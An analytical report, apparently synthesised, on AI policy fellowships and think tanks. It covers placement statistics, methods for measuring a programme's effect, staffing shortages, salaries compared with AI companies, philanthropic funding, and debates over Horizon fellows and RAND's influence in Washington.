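| Programme | Reported result | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI fellowships | About 60% of alumni | A longer-term role in AI governance a year later |
| Horizon | Over 90% of alumni | A full-time role in policy or government after the fellowship |
| TechCongress | 30 of 123 fellows, or 24% | A full-time job on the staff of Congress |
| GovAI remote policy course, 2025 | 90% of those who answered a survey | Would strongly recommend the course |

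Horizon's 90% and TechCongress's 24% aren't directly comparable, because a former fellow working at the Department of Commerce would count towards Horizon's figure but not TechCongress's. TechCongress gave its figure when it opened applications for 2026, so some of the 123 may still have been serving as fellows. GovAI's measure, like TechCongress's, is fairly strict. Its remaining 40% includes people who went on to graduate study or technical work on AI safety, and many of them may be doing what they hoped to do.

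GovAI's 60% figure also dates from when the programme was smaller. GovAI published it at the start of 2026, before any of the 2025 fellows had been out of the programme for a year, so it must come from earlier cohorts. It is therefore not yet clear whether the rate held up when the number of fellows more than doubled. The figure also excludes the Washington fellowship, which began in October 2025.

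The IAPS fellowship page lists employers that have hired its alumni, including RAND, the Institute for Progress and IAPS itself, but doesn't give a placement rate. The list shows that a fellow can get a job at these places, though each may have hired only one.

The survey result for GovAI's remote course is the weakest evidence of the four. Sixteen people finished the course, so 90% of respondents is at most about 14 people, and the dropouts presumably liked it less. Since many people take such courses to do their current jobs better, it would be more useful to ask participants six months later whether they had used anything they learned.

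### Why successful alumni prove little

All these programmes choose people who were already likely to do well. Yvette Bourcicot, a 2026 IAPS fellow, is a lawyer, Air Force veteran and former senior US Army official who co-wrote the Defense Department's first governance framework for AI-enabled weapons. If she takes an influential post in AI policy, few people will credit her 12 weeks at a think tank. A recent graduate who beat 190 other applicants might also have succeeded without the fellowship, though this is less obvious.

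Applicants' motivation causes a similar problem. People who apply to Horizon want to work in government, and many would have kept trying if Horizon had turned them down. Measuring the fellowship's effect requires estimating how many alumni would have similar jobs without it, which can't be done from figures on alumni alone.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, drew on interviews with several current and former Horizon fellows and other people in American policy. Horizon had placed just over 50 people at the time. All the fellows interviewed said that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, and all planned to stay. Everyone who had finished the fellowship by then was still in policy or public service.

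This is some evidence that the fellowship affected careers, since people often know what made them change course. But the fellows had good reason to be grateful to Horizon, and none of them could know what they would have done if it had rejected them. Founders Pledge had no comparison group and thought it was too early to judge this effect confidently.

### Comparing fellows with near misses

A better comparison would be with applicants who only just missed a place. If a programme has 40 places and ranks its finalists, the people ranked 41st to 50th wanted the same thing as those ranked 31st to 40th, passed the same stages and scored almost as well. Sackett and colleagues found that even good selection methods predict performance only moderately, so the two groups should have had very similar prospects. If those who missed out do much worse over the next few years, the fellowship is the most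 likely reason.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of 80 GovAI fellows have a long-term role in AI governance a year later, and so do 45% of the 80 best applicants GovAI rejected. That is 48 fellows and 36 rejected applicants, so the fellowship would deserve credit for about 12 careers rather than 48.

Even that would be uncertain. The margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 80 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 80) ≈ 0.15

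so the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to 30 percentage points. Comparing only the last 20 people admitted with the first 20 rejected would make the groups more alike, but would double the margin. GovAI would need to combine several years of cohorts to learn much.

Other difficulties would remain. Someone IAPS rejects may get into GovAI's programme a few months later, and the comparison would measure the benefit of IAPS over GovAI rather than over no fellowship. Rejected applicants are less likely to answer a survey, though researchers could look up many of their careers online. The results would also apply mainly to people near the cut-off. The strongest applicants may need a fellowship less or get more out of it.

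A programme could make the comparison cleaner by drawing lots for its last few places among finalists it can't tell apart. This would be at least as fair as choosing on tiny differences in interview scores. Candidates might dislike it, and mentors who have the final say over matches would have to accept whoever won the draw.

In 2025 GovAI built its first comprehensive database of what its alumni did next, which it plans to use to improve outreach, selection and career support. Adding finalists who did not get a place would take little extra work, if they agreed.

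Even an accurate measure of a fellowship's effect on its fellows wouldn't show its effect on the field. If a think tank has one vacancy and hires a former fellow instead of an equally good candidate, the fellowship has changed who got the job without adding anyone to the field. The fellowship does more good when the former fellow is better than the person the think tank would otherwise have hired, or when the post would have stayed empty.

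Fellowships could also be useful even if they taught fellows nothing. IAPS saves other employers work by reading 5,600 applications and interviewing the best applicants. Fellows might go on to have much more successful careers than applicants who narrowly missed out, entirely because employers trust this selection. A programme that is useful mainly for its selection could help more people by also recommending its best rejected finalists.

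### Who can't take a full-time place

The greater financial risk of a fellowship often comes after it ends. Somebody who earns $90,000 a year would make about $20,800 in 12 weeks, so a $21,000 stipend in Washington covers the lost pay. But if that person then spends four months looking for work, they lose $30,000 in pay. IAPS provides access to healthcare benefits only during the fellowship, which matters to Americans who get their insurance through an employer. Parents, carers and people with little in savings therefore take a bigger risk than a student who can go back to university in the autumn.

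Location requirements also exclude some applicants. GovAI's Washington fellows have to live in the city for three months, while IAPS fellows can work remotely after the first two weeks. GovAI pays for travel to Washington, but fellows have to cover rent there from their stipend, possibly while still paying rent at home.

Foreign applicants have fewer options. IAPS and GovAI can't sponsor visas for their Washington fellowships. IAPS can take remote fellows from many countries, but they have to get their own visas for the first two weeks, and IAPS gives them only a letter of invitation. According to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, Horizon's 2025 cohort was open only to US citizens, permanent residents and foreign students with temporary permission to work. Talos strongly prefers EU citizens because some of the jobs it prepares people for are open only to them.

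Some programmes allow part-time work. RAND lets most people at CAST work part-time. IAPS offers a few part-time places to exceptional candidates, and GovAI may offer them to people already working on related subjects in Washington. LawAI does not consider part-time scholars. GovAI also says it may be able to help if the pay is a barrier.

Part-time fellowships are easier to fit around a job than full-time ones, but less useful to employers. An FAS fellow works roughly 100 hours over five months and meets individually with an FAS mentor once a month, while a full-time IAPS fellow works about 480 hours and meets with a mentor every week. The FAS program may be enough for someone who already has a good idea and needs help getting it to the right official, but it probably doesn't give a mentor enough time with a fellow to judge how they would do as a colleague.

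Horizon's Career Accelerator, a remote, part-time program, tries to ease the financial strain of changing careers with grants of up to $100,000. La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) recommends it to, among others, mid-career people who need money and contacts during a transition of three to 12 months. An early 2026 advert, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, reported 45 people in the second cohort and 15 grants approved so far. Horizon hoped to reach 100 to 150 people a year and distribute more than $1 million. A million dollars would fund ten maximum grants, or about $8,000 each for 125 people, which is roughly a month's pay for most mid-career participants.

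## Where staff go next and whether the field is short of people

Many posts that bring people into AI think tanks last a year or less, so these organisations lose staff by design. GovAI welcomed 11 research scholars in 2025, and only three were still on its staff page in November 2026. Scholars can't renew their one-year contracts, so most of the others would have had to leave however well they did.

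### What alumni lists show

Scholars who left GovAI in 2025 went to the UK AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Microsoft, according to GovAI's annual report. Some of that year's fellows also joined the AI Security Institute. Others went to think tanks such as LawAI and the Foundation for American Innovation, or to Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The report doesn't give the number of people who went to each.

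GovAI does give the current jobs of its 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows, which makes a rough count possible.

| Where GovAI's affiliates worked in November 2026 | People |
|---|---|
| Other think tanks and policy institutes | 10 |
| Universities and university laboratories | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 |
| Government | 1 |
| Other companies, funders and research bodies | 6 |

At least four of these people were on GovAI's staff, but most may never have been. Allan Dafoe, the founder, now works on strategy and governance at Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who helped to found and lead GovAI, moved to OpenAI and later into government, where she is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute. Elizabeth Seger and Amelia Michael, both former scholars, work at other think tanks.

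CSET's best-known alumni went to the White House in 2021, but its web pages are little help in tracing the rest. The page *Ashton Garriott* describes a former analyst's studies and his earlier job at the MITRE Corporation, and *Alexandra Vreeman* gives similar background on a former communications specialist. Neither page lists the person's next employer.

Lists written to attract applicants leave out everyone who couldn't find a job or lost interest. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* names the National Security Council, the Senate, the Heritage Foundation and many other places where its "alumni, affiliates, and staff" have worked. Someone who left the White House to join GovAI would count the same as someone who moved the other way. ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, from another fellowship programme, highlights only people who now work on reducing the risks of frontier AI. GovAI also reports that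 about 60% of former fellows are in longer-term AI governance roles after a year, which is more useful because it at least counts the fellows who aren't in such roles.

### The claim that qualified people are scarce

80,000 Hours says technical governance has "far more roles open than people qualified to fill them", but gives no count of either. GovAI rejected more than 99% of its fellowship applicants in 2025, and one organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post, according to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an interview study of people trying to enter the field. Several interviewees found it odd that posts could attract so many applicants and still stay empty for months.

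The two sides are partly talking about different people. The claim of a shortage concerns people who can read a machine learning paper or judge an evaluation, and a count of applications doesn't show how many applicants can. Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports, from her own unpublished research, that at least a few governance fellowships took fewer people than they had room for, possibly because too few applicants met the basic requirements.

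Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) is the nearest thing to a public count of jobs. It covers three years of AI safety and security adverts from the 80,000 Hours job board. Policy was among the main skills in 890 of them, or about 300 a year across all countries and levels of seniority. Only 414 combined policy with research, as most think tank research posts do. Her best guess is that several hundred people a year complete governance fellowships. These graduates alone could therefore fill most or all of the policy jobs on the board, if employers thought them qualified.

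The board leaves out closed hiring rounds and many ordinary government jobs, and Zurek suspects it greatly underrepresents senior posts. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with a general shortage of people who want to work on AI policy. A shortage of particular kinds of people is much more plausible.

The field may be short of advocates. Michael Dickens, who reviewed parts of the field for Rethink Priorities, cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. He wants more people to draft bills and talk to politicians. The ratio can't show what the right balance would be, since one advocate might use several researchers' work.

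### Too few experienced people

Employers could easily be short of experienced staff while most of their applicants are beginners. The hiring managers who spoke to MATS Research preferred people who need little supervision. They gave more weight to the opinion of a colleague who had worked with a candidate than to interviews or publications. Some found even a three-month fellowship too short to show whether a person could work independently.

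Think tanks' job adverts fit this account. In 2026, CSET and IAPS were both advertising for people to lead research teams. These adverts show that the employers wanted team leaders, but not that the posts were hard to fill.

In the forum discussion *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, wrote that applicants with great credentials often lack the particular skills and background knowledge a job needs, and that an organisation may not have the management capacity to absorb more people. The person who had started the discussion asked why, in that case, organisations with money didn't spend more of it on managers and training. He pointed out that technology companies desperate for staff during the pandemic had hired people who weren't a perfect fit. Another commenter compared the field to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the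 city and runs out after 50 customers.

GovAI's recent growth suggests that the objection has some merit. GovAI named one research manager in its report on 2025 and had five by November 2026. One of them, Verena Heusser, had joined as an associate 15 months earlier. An organisation that can afford to train managers may therefore be able to do so fairly quickly. Researchers who can set an agenda and judge other people's work probably take longer to train.

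### How more training can leave the shortage unchanged

A small example shows why that delay matters. All its numbers are invented. Suppose think tanks have 90 senior research posts but only 60 senior researchers, so 30 posts are empty. Each year a fifth of the seniors, 12 people, leave. Each year 24 juniors join, and half of them last five years and become senior. The number of seniors changes as follows:

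Seniors next year = seniors this year − departures + promotions

With 12 departures and 12 promotions, the total stays at 60 and the shortage at 30.

If fellowships helped think tanks to double their junior hiring to 48 a year from the start of 2027, none of the extra juniors would become senior until 2032. The table compares this with keeping junior hiring unchanged and halving the rate at which seniors leave.

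| End of year | Empty senior posts if junior hiring doubles | Empty senior posts if the senior departure rate halves |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 30 |
| 2027 | 30 | 24 |
| 2029 | 30 | 14 |
| 2031 | 30 | 5 |
| 2032 | 18 | 2 |
| 2033 | 8 | 0 |
| 2035 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling junior hiring eventually reduces the shortage, but for five years it has no effect on it and makes the seniors' jobs harder. If juniors who drop out do so at a steady rate, each senior would supervise about three juniors in 2031 instead of one or two. Some juniors might get so little help that they leave early, which would make the shortage last longer than the table shows.

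The result depends heavily on juniors taking five years to become senior. If they could do it in two, the shortage would start to fall in 2029. Wildeford thinks a newcomer can master a narrow subject within a year, which is a reason for optimism, but a senior researcher also needs to know how to run a project and whom to call in government.

Think tanks could also recruit experienced people from other fields. In the example, recruiting six such people a year would reduce the 2027 shortage as much as halving the departure rate would.

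### Experienced people who can't get in

*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 established professionals trying to move into AI safety and seven people who lead organisations or recruit for them. The professionals had about 15 years of experience on average, in fields such as law, government and technology. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of the professionals thought employers were too cautious, and the paper includes accounts of organisations that said openly that they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person.

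Five people on the hiring side described screening questions about which events candidates had attended or whether they knew the community's vocabulary. Candidates can learn these things only by spending time in the community, so the questions favour people already in it. A reader with more than 20 years in public health, much of it in government, commented that several people had called former officials too "rigid and rule-bound" for AI work. This objection is odd because employers in the field also complain that governance candidates have never worked in government.

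Some caution may be sensible, since one organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. The study also probably overstates the problem, because most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, and people who had moved into the field easily had less reason to do so. It covers AI safety in general, so think tanks may be better or worse than average. But if their hiring is at all similar, employers are causing part of the shortage of senior people themselves.

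### Location, citizenship and money

Location can rule out candidates who have the right experience. Zurek notes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that people who work on American policy usually have to spend a lot of time in Washington, and those who work on EU policy in Brussels. Citizenship and clearance rules for some government posts shrink the pool further, as do requirements for a degree in law or policy. A government that needs a citizen with a clearance who understands cyberattacks and will live in the capital may have very few people to choose from.

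These limits help explain why some security posts in Washington are hard to fill. They don't explain why GovAI rejects so many people in London, where it can sponsor visas, or why IAPS rejects so many when it can employ people in most countries.

Money explains those rejections better. GovAI ended 2025 with 17 people on its research team and hoped to expand it by 25–50% in 2026, or four to nine researchers. Even if 50 excellent candidates had applied, it would have turned most of them away. Its spending had almost doubled in a year, to $11.9 million, and about 60% of that went on staff.

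A lack of experienced candidates can explain why a funded post stays empty for months, but a tight budget can't. Saying that a field "needs" people doesn't distinguish a shortage of candidates from a shortage of money. If a ministry would benefit from ten more AI analysts but can pay for two, somebody studying the problem will see a need for ten people, but job seekers will find only two vacancies.

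### What AI companies pay

AI companies now offer policy jobs that closely resemble think tank research. Anthropic has advertised for a *Geopolitics Analyst, Policy* to follow computing power, new models and government policy in other countries, read foreign-language sources, and brief officials and congressional staff. The company asks for at least seven years of relevant experience and strong skills in researching Chinese industry and policy. Much of this work would be familiar to the IAPS team that studies China. Anthropic has also set up the Anthropic Institute to publish research on its AI systems' effects on the economy and on security threats.

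OpenAI's *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead*, based in Washington, would manage the company's relations with the government agencies that test its models. OpenAI prefers candidates with a TS/SCI clearance, which gives access to some of the most closely guarded US secrets. A think tank's technical analyst might also consider OpenAI's *Senior Technical Advisor, National Security Policy, Global Affairs* (2026). The most senior think tank post in the comparison below is the *Policy Director* role that IAPS advertised.

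| Post | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| IAPS researcher, 2025 | $60,000–110,000 |
| IAPS senior researcher, compute policy, 2025 | $111,000–220,000 |
| GovAI research fellow, 2026 | $134,500–170,000 |
| IAPS policy director, 2026 | $141,000–180,000 |
| OpenAI senior technical adviser, 2026 | $136,800–325,000, plus equity |
| OpenAI cyber evaluation lead | $252,000–342,000, plus equity |
| Anthropic geopolitics analyst | $265,000–295,000 |
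| Anthropic Institute analyst | $295,000–345,000 |

Anthropic's lowest salary for a geopolitics analyst is $45,000 above IAPS's highest for a senior researcher and $85,000 above IAPS's highest for a policy director. OpenAI's adviser, by contrast, could start on about the same pay as a GovAI research fellow, although the top of OpenAI's range is almost twice as high and equity could add a great deal.

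None of the company jobs is clearly for a beginner, so these adverts can't confirm 80,000 Hours' warning that the gap widens with seniority. But they suggest that companies compete most for the experienced people think tanks find hardest to replace.

It is much less clear how many people leave think tanks for the money. Neither GovAI nor CSET publishes people's reasons for leaving, and more of GovAI's affiliates work at other think tanks than at AI companies. Low pay may do as much harm by discouraging people from applying. If a think tank can't fill a post at $180,000 when a company pays $280,000 for similar work, suitable people may well exist but work elsewhere.

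### New competition for the same people

Zurek's count of job adverts gives some idea of who competes with think tanks for staff. Her category of AI companies covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, and her non-profits include campaign groups and technical organisations as well as think tanks.

| Employer | Adverts, March 2023 to March 2026 | Adverts that list policy skills |
|---|---|---|
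| AI companies | 645 | 90 |
| Non-profits | 440 | 131 |
| Public bodies | 386 | 212 |
| Universities | 229 | 51 |

On this board, governments advertised more than twice as many policy jobs as AI companies did. The UK AI Security Institute posted 215 of the 386 public-sector adverts, almost half as many as all 53 non-profits together. Companies competed more strongly with think tanks for security specialists, since 314 of the companies' 645 adverts listed information security. A researcher able to help RAND study the theft of model weights could also get a job at a company protecting them.

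Companies are also expanding their policy teams. In March 2026 Anthropic's *Join our team* page listed at least eight policy and government affairs posts, including four for handling relations with American states, each in a different region. Another Anthropic advert was for someone to work with government safety institutes and outside evaluators on tests of its models before release. OpenAI created its cyber post in response to new government testing. A government that hires people to examine AI models can therefore also increase demand for staff at the companies, which need people to deal with the examiners.

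Outside auditors will soon want some of the same staff. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire such auditors by 31 December and to form internal safety teams. 80,000 Hours describes auditors' work as testing models for dangerous capabilities and checking companies' security and use of computing power. Think tanks' technical analysts know these subjects well. If each company's auditor needed only five specialists, the six would need 30, nearly twice the size of GovAI's research team at the end of 2025. Accounting and security firms could retrain some of their staff, but they would have had less than a month before the deadline.

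### Whether a departure is a loss

GovAI says it develops people partly to reduce shortages of expertise in government, industry and civil society, so a scholar who leaves for the UK AI Security Institute counts as a success. CSET had a similar aim from the start, and its chip researchers who moved to the White House could do things there that they couldn't do at Georgetown.

The opposite view is that departures harm the think tank and the people who stay. When a team leader goes, junior researchers lose their supervisor, officials lose a contact they trusted, and a study may never get finished. The think tank has paid for years of learning that now benefits someone else. It can replace a departing fellow from thousands of applicants, but training another team leader may take years.

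Where the person goes also matters. Someone who joins a government institute still works for the public, unlike someone who joins a company's policy team. Dickens thinks that AI companies mainly lobby against safety regulation and that their policy work is therefore mostly counterproductive. That is a sweeping claim, and he says he has no background in policy. It also fits some jobs better than others. For example, an Anthropic employee who arranges outside tests of its models may be doing what a think tank recommended.

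One-year scholar posts are meant to lead to other jobs, so a scholar's departure shouldn't count as a loss. Losing senior staff hurts a think tank, even when the field as a whole gains. GovAI has partly avoided this problem by lending scholars to the British technology ministry and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy. The host gets an expert and the scholar gets direct experience of policymaking, which also benefits GovAI if the scholar returns.

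## Who pays for the research and how that affects hiring

A think tank's donors largely determine how many people it can employ and on which subjects. Money for AI policy research comes from foundations, government agencies, companies and individuals, and the mix differs a lot between organisations. RAND does contract work for government agencies, but donors support much of the research at its centre CAST. In its report on 2025, GovAI thanks the philanthropic funders Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, as well as people who gave through two donation websites. Horizon refuses money from governments and companies, according to fundsforNGOs, a site for charities looking for grants.

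### Coefficient Giving

The donor mentioned most often is Coefficient Giving, which funded CSET and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main backers are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Their foundation, Good Ventures, lists some of the same grants.

Several public records give the size of individual grants. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* is a list of grants. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024) cover grants to RAND. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026) copies a later entry from the foundation's database. Grantable, a fundraising site, collects US tax filings on Horizon.

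| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Policy training, its graduate school, a China research centre, a research fund |
| Horizon | 2023 | $11.8 million | Not stated |
| RAND | 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
| GovAI | February 2025 | $2,995,207 | General support |
| Oxford AI Governance Initiative | Early 2025 | $5,423,018 | Not stated |
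| RAND | September 2025 | $10 million | AI evaluation and testing |

It is hard to work out how much of an organisation's income comes from the foundation. The 2025 grant to GovAI equals about 25% of what GovAI spent that year, but it may cover a longer period, and GovAI doesn't publish how much each donor gave. There are better records for Horizon, which received $30.1 million from eleven funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures supplied 39% of that. Another $14 million of the total came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage accounts for wealthy donors and pass on grants without having to name the donors in their filings. Moskovitz and his wife therefore supplied between 39% and 86% of Horizon's funding, depending on how much of that $14 million was theirs. The figures for GovAI and Horizon don't show how much the whole field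 relies on the foundation, because the field includes organisations that the foundation doesn't support.

The foundation also backs particular people. After Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, moved to RAND, the foundation gave RAND money to spend at his discretion. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the account of the foundation's 2018 hiring round, recommended both gifts. Matheny also once sat on Horizon's advisory board, and Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had helped launch CSET under him.

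### How a grant becomes a post

In its last open call for AI governance projects, Coefficient Giving typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one to two years, according to *Request for Proposals*, a notice on an effective altruism opportunities board. GovAI's spending gives a rough idea of how many staff a grant that size could support. It spent $11.9 million in 2025 and had about 35 full-time staff on average, or about $340,000 per staff member. Adding one researcher would cost less, because this figure includes fellows' pay and the fitting out of a new London office.

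Suppose a think tank wins $1 million a year for two years, starting in January 2027, to study chip smuggling. That pays for about three posts at GovAI's average cost. Advertising, testing and notice periods take until May, so the new researchers have 20 months of funding left. The director will want to ask for a renewal by the spring of 2028, when the researchers will have been at work for about a year. Few directors would promise permanent jobs under those conditions. They also have good reason to choose people who can publish quickly without much supervision, which makes it even harder for a beginner to get hired.

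Grant length is probably only part of the reason think tanks use fixed-term contracts, since a short contract also works as a trial. The link between funding and contract length is clearest at Horizon, which offers one or two years of funding for a full-time post, according to its advert on a Rutgers jobs page. When that funding runs out, the host has to find money for the salary or lose the fellow.

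Grants also influence which posts exist. RAND received its $10 million for evaluation and testing in September 2025, and by February it was looking for someone to lead a team building tests of AI models' hacking skills. The timing suggests that the gift helped to create the job, though RAND also expected government agencies to commission many of the tests. Founders Pledge gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience $100,000 while the centre was building up its communications, so the grant is more likely to lead to a job for a press officer than for a researcher. Dickens argues that donors across the field put too much into research, citing quick estimates that work on getting AI safety ideas adopted receives less than a tenth as much. If those estimates are roughly right, donors' choices partly explain why there are few jobs for people who draft bills or lobby.

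### When a large donor changes its mind

The most abrupt loss of a donor came in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt and his FTX Future Fund dissolved. He had set up the fund less than a year earlier, and it had promised large sums to effective altruist projects, many of them on AI. Anyone whose salary depended on it needed another donor.

Most changes are gentler than that. Coefficient Giving closed its open call on 25 January 2026 and hadn't decided when to hold another. It expected to give more to AI governance that year, but wanted its staff to spend more time looking for gaps in the field and less time reading applications. An established think tank would lose little from this. A new one unknown to the foundation now has to get noticed first, so personal contacts matter more for founders, as they already do for job seekers. Smaller funds can help, but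 one that gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000 warned of possible delays while it reorganised, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

If GovAI lost a sum the size of its February 2025 grant, it would have to cut spending by the cost of almost nine average posts. It might not dismiss anyone, because its research scholars leave after a year anyway and the easiest saving would be to take on fewer new ones. Much of the loss could therefore fall on people trying to enter the field, who might never know that the jobs had been planned.

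### Politico's report on the Horizon fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Three senators were helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, write AI laws, and each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Politico tied the fellows to a network that wanted Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks. Critics feared this would distract Congress from rules on present harms that would constrain technology companies sooner.

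Zwetsloot replied the following month in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy had provided almost $3 million for the first group of fellows and had housed the project until it could become a separate charity, but he said he had run it independently from the start. Horizon took no policy positions, and fellows and their hosts decided what to work on. Its fundraising policy barred it from taking money from anyone who wanted to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. On fellows from AI companies, he said some former employees were quite critical of the companies they had left.

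The work Zwetsloot described doesn't look much like a campaign about long-term risk. One fellow had helped run the government's free COVID test programme, and others had studied how to audit AI tools for fairness. But he chose these examples himself, and his reply deals better with control over fellows' work than with how fellows are selected. A programme can leave its fellows entirely free and still choose people who already share its donor's worries. Horizon has since denied screening applicants for ideology, but an outsider would need to compare the views of successful and unsuccessful applicants to check this.

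Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert is harder to defend, because Horizon now publishes a list of its fellows and Open Philanthropy published its grants. But a voter who phoned a senator's office in 2023 would have had no particular reason to look up who was paying the senator's AI adviser.

### RAND and President Biden's AI order

According to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND researchers had been key influences on the requirements in President Biden's executive order on AI. The order made AI companies report to the government on their most powerful models. Politico also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. It described Matheny and his colleague Jeff Alstott, who had worked together at the White House, as well-known effective altruists.

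RAND stood by its influence on policy. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said RAND exists to study the critical topics of the day and share its findings, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). Matheny had already told an internal meeting in October that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action expected the following week. Open Philanthropy said it funded RAND to produce information that policymakers need to make wise decisions, and that it had been impressed by Matheny's record.

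There is good evidence that RAND influenced the order, and governments use think tanks for this purpose. It is much less clear that a donor bought the result. The $10.5 million gift came in the same month as the order, probably too late to pay for the work behind it. An earlier gift in April, of roughly $4.5 million if Politico's total is right, could have paid for that work. But Matheny and Alstott held their views on AI before RAND got either gift. The money more likely allowed people with those views to hire staff and work faster, which is still influence even if nobody dictated the order's wording.

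### The dispute since 2023

Later critics had quite different complaints about the same network. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) attacked it from the left for using its access to the Biden White House to promote an arms race with China. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* objected to the network's gloomy view of AI and put Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND at $25 million.

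The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* returned to Horizon in late 2025 and concentrated on chips. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act that August. The bill would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The timing is weak evidence that the fellow did, because many Republicans distrust China enough to support such a bill without a fellow's persuasion.

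Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that Horizon's fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on policies that mattered to their funders. He described them as people the AI industry was placing in Congress. Horizon takes no corporate money, so that description doesn't fit, but his concern about conflicts of interest still applies, because a foundation that has spent years arguing for a policy also has a stake in it. Senator Ted Cruz had made a similar complaint to federal agencies in 2024. Horizon repeated that it takes no positions and said that its fellows and donors came from across the political spectrum.

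By 2026 much more of the money was going openly into persuasion. In July the advocacy group Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win Republicans and conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). That is half of what Horizon received from its recorded funders in three years. In November Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called on the next Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). It is now difficult to treat an interest in AI safety as the mark of one donor's network, as Politico's critics had.

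### Whether shared money selects people who think alike

The claim that this network hires people who think alike is about the combined effect of several reasonable steps. A foundation pays for posts on the subjects it cares about, a careers adviser with the same funder recommends them, and employers then ask people they trust for names. Together, these steps could keep out people with different views even if nobody meant to.

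Coefficient Giving called for projects that reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so a researcher who thinks biased hiring software is the more urgent problem would have had little to apply for. 80,000 Hours names Coefficient Giving as its main funder and lists both the foundation and several of its grantees among its top organisations for policy research. It discloses the connection beside the foundation's entry. Some fellowships are also financially linked. Horizon has made grants to TechCongress ($240,000) and the Federation of American Scientists ($544,000), according to the charity database Impala. Someone with unusual views therefore has fewer independent judges to try than the number of programmes suggests, although these links don't show that the programmes choose the same people.

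The most detailed academic account is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. They argue that effective altruists and others worried about human extinction have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. The study examines how this happens in web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, which is based on close observation of a group's habits, and says it found heavy reliance on trust and reputation and a risk of "epistemic monoculture".

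In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed described the community as small but very well funded when the research began in 2022. She said many of the people drawn to it had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics or statistics, with some from philosophy and physics, and had read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

The study is better evidence about how the community works than about who gets hired. None of the four places it examined was a think tank's hiring process. Ahmed's team started with the FTX Future Fund, whose founder was an effective altruist, so they were likely to find effective altruists. They deliberately did not closely study rival groups, such as AI ethics researchers, who may have favourite books and trusted friends of their own. Ahmed also once held a position at the AI Now Institute, which competes with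 this community for officials' attention, though that doesn't make her wrong any more than Matheny's connections make RAND wrong.

People inside the field have made similar criticisms. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. Common answers were that it was too insular and didn't think independently enough. But the answers varied a good deal. Some experts blamed the movement for supporting the leading AI companies and others for calling for a pause in AI development, so people who share friends, books and donors can still disagree about what governments should do.

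*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes a separate complaint, that researchers on AI alignment are mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular families, who may overlook harms that people like them rarely suffer. The complaint concerns technical researchers, and think tanks also recruit lawyers, soldiers and civil servants. But in policy work too, unpaid preparation and personal recommendations favour people with money and contacts.

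### Employers and donors outside the network

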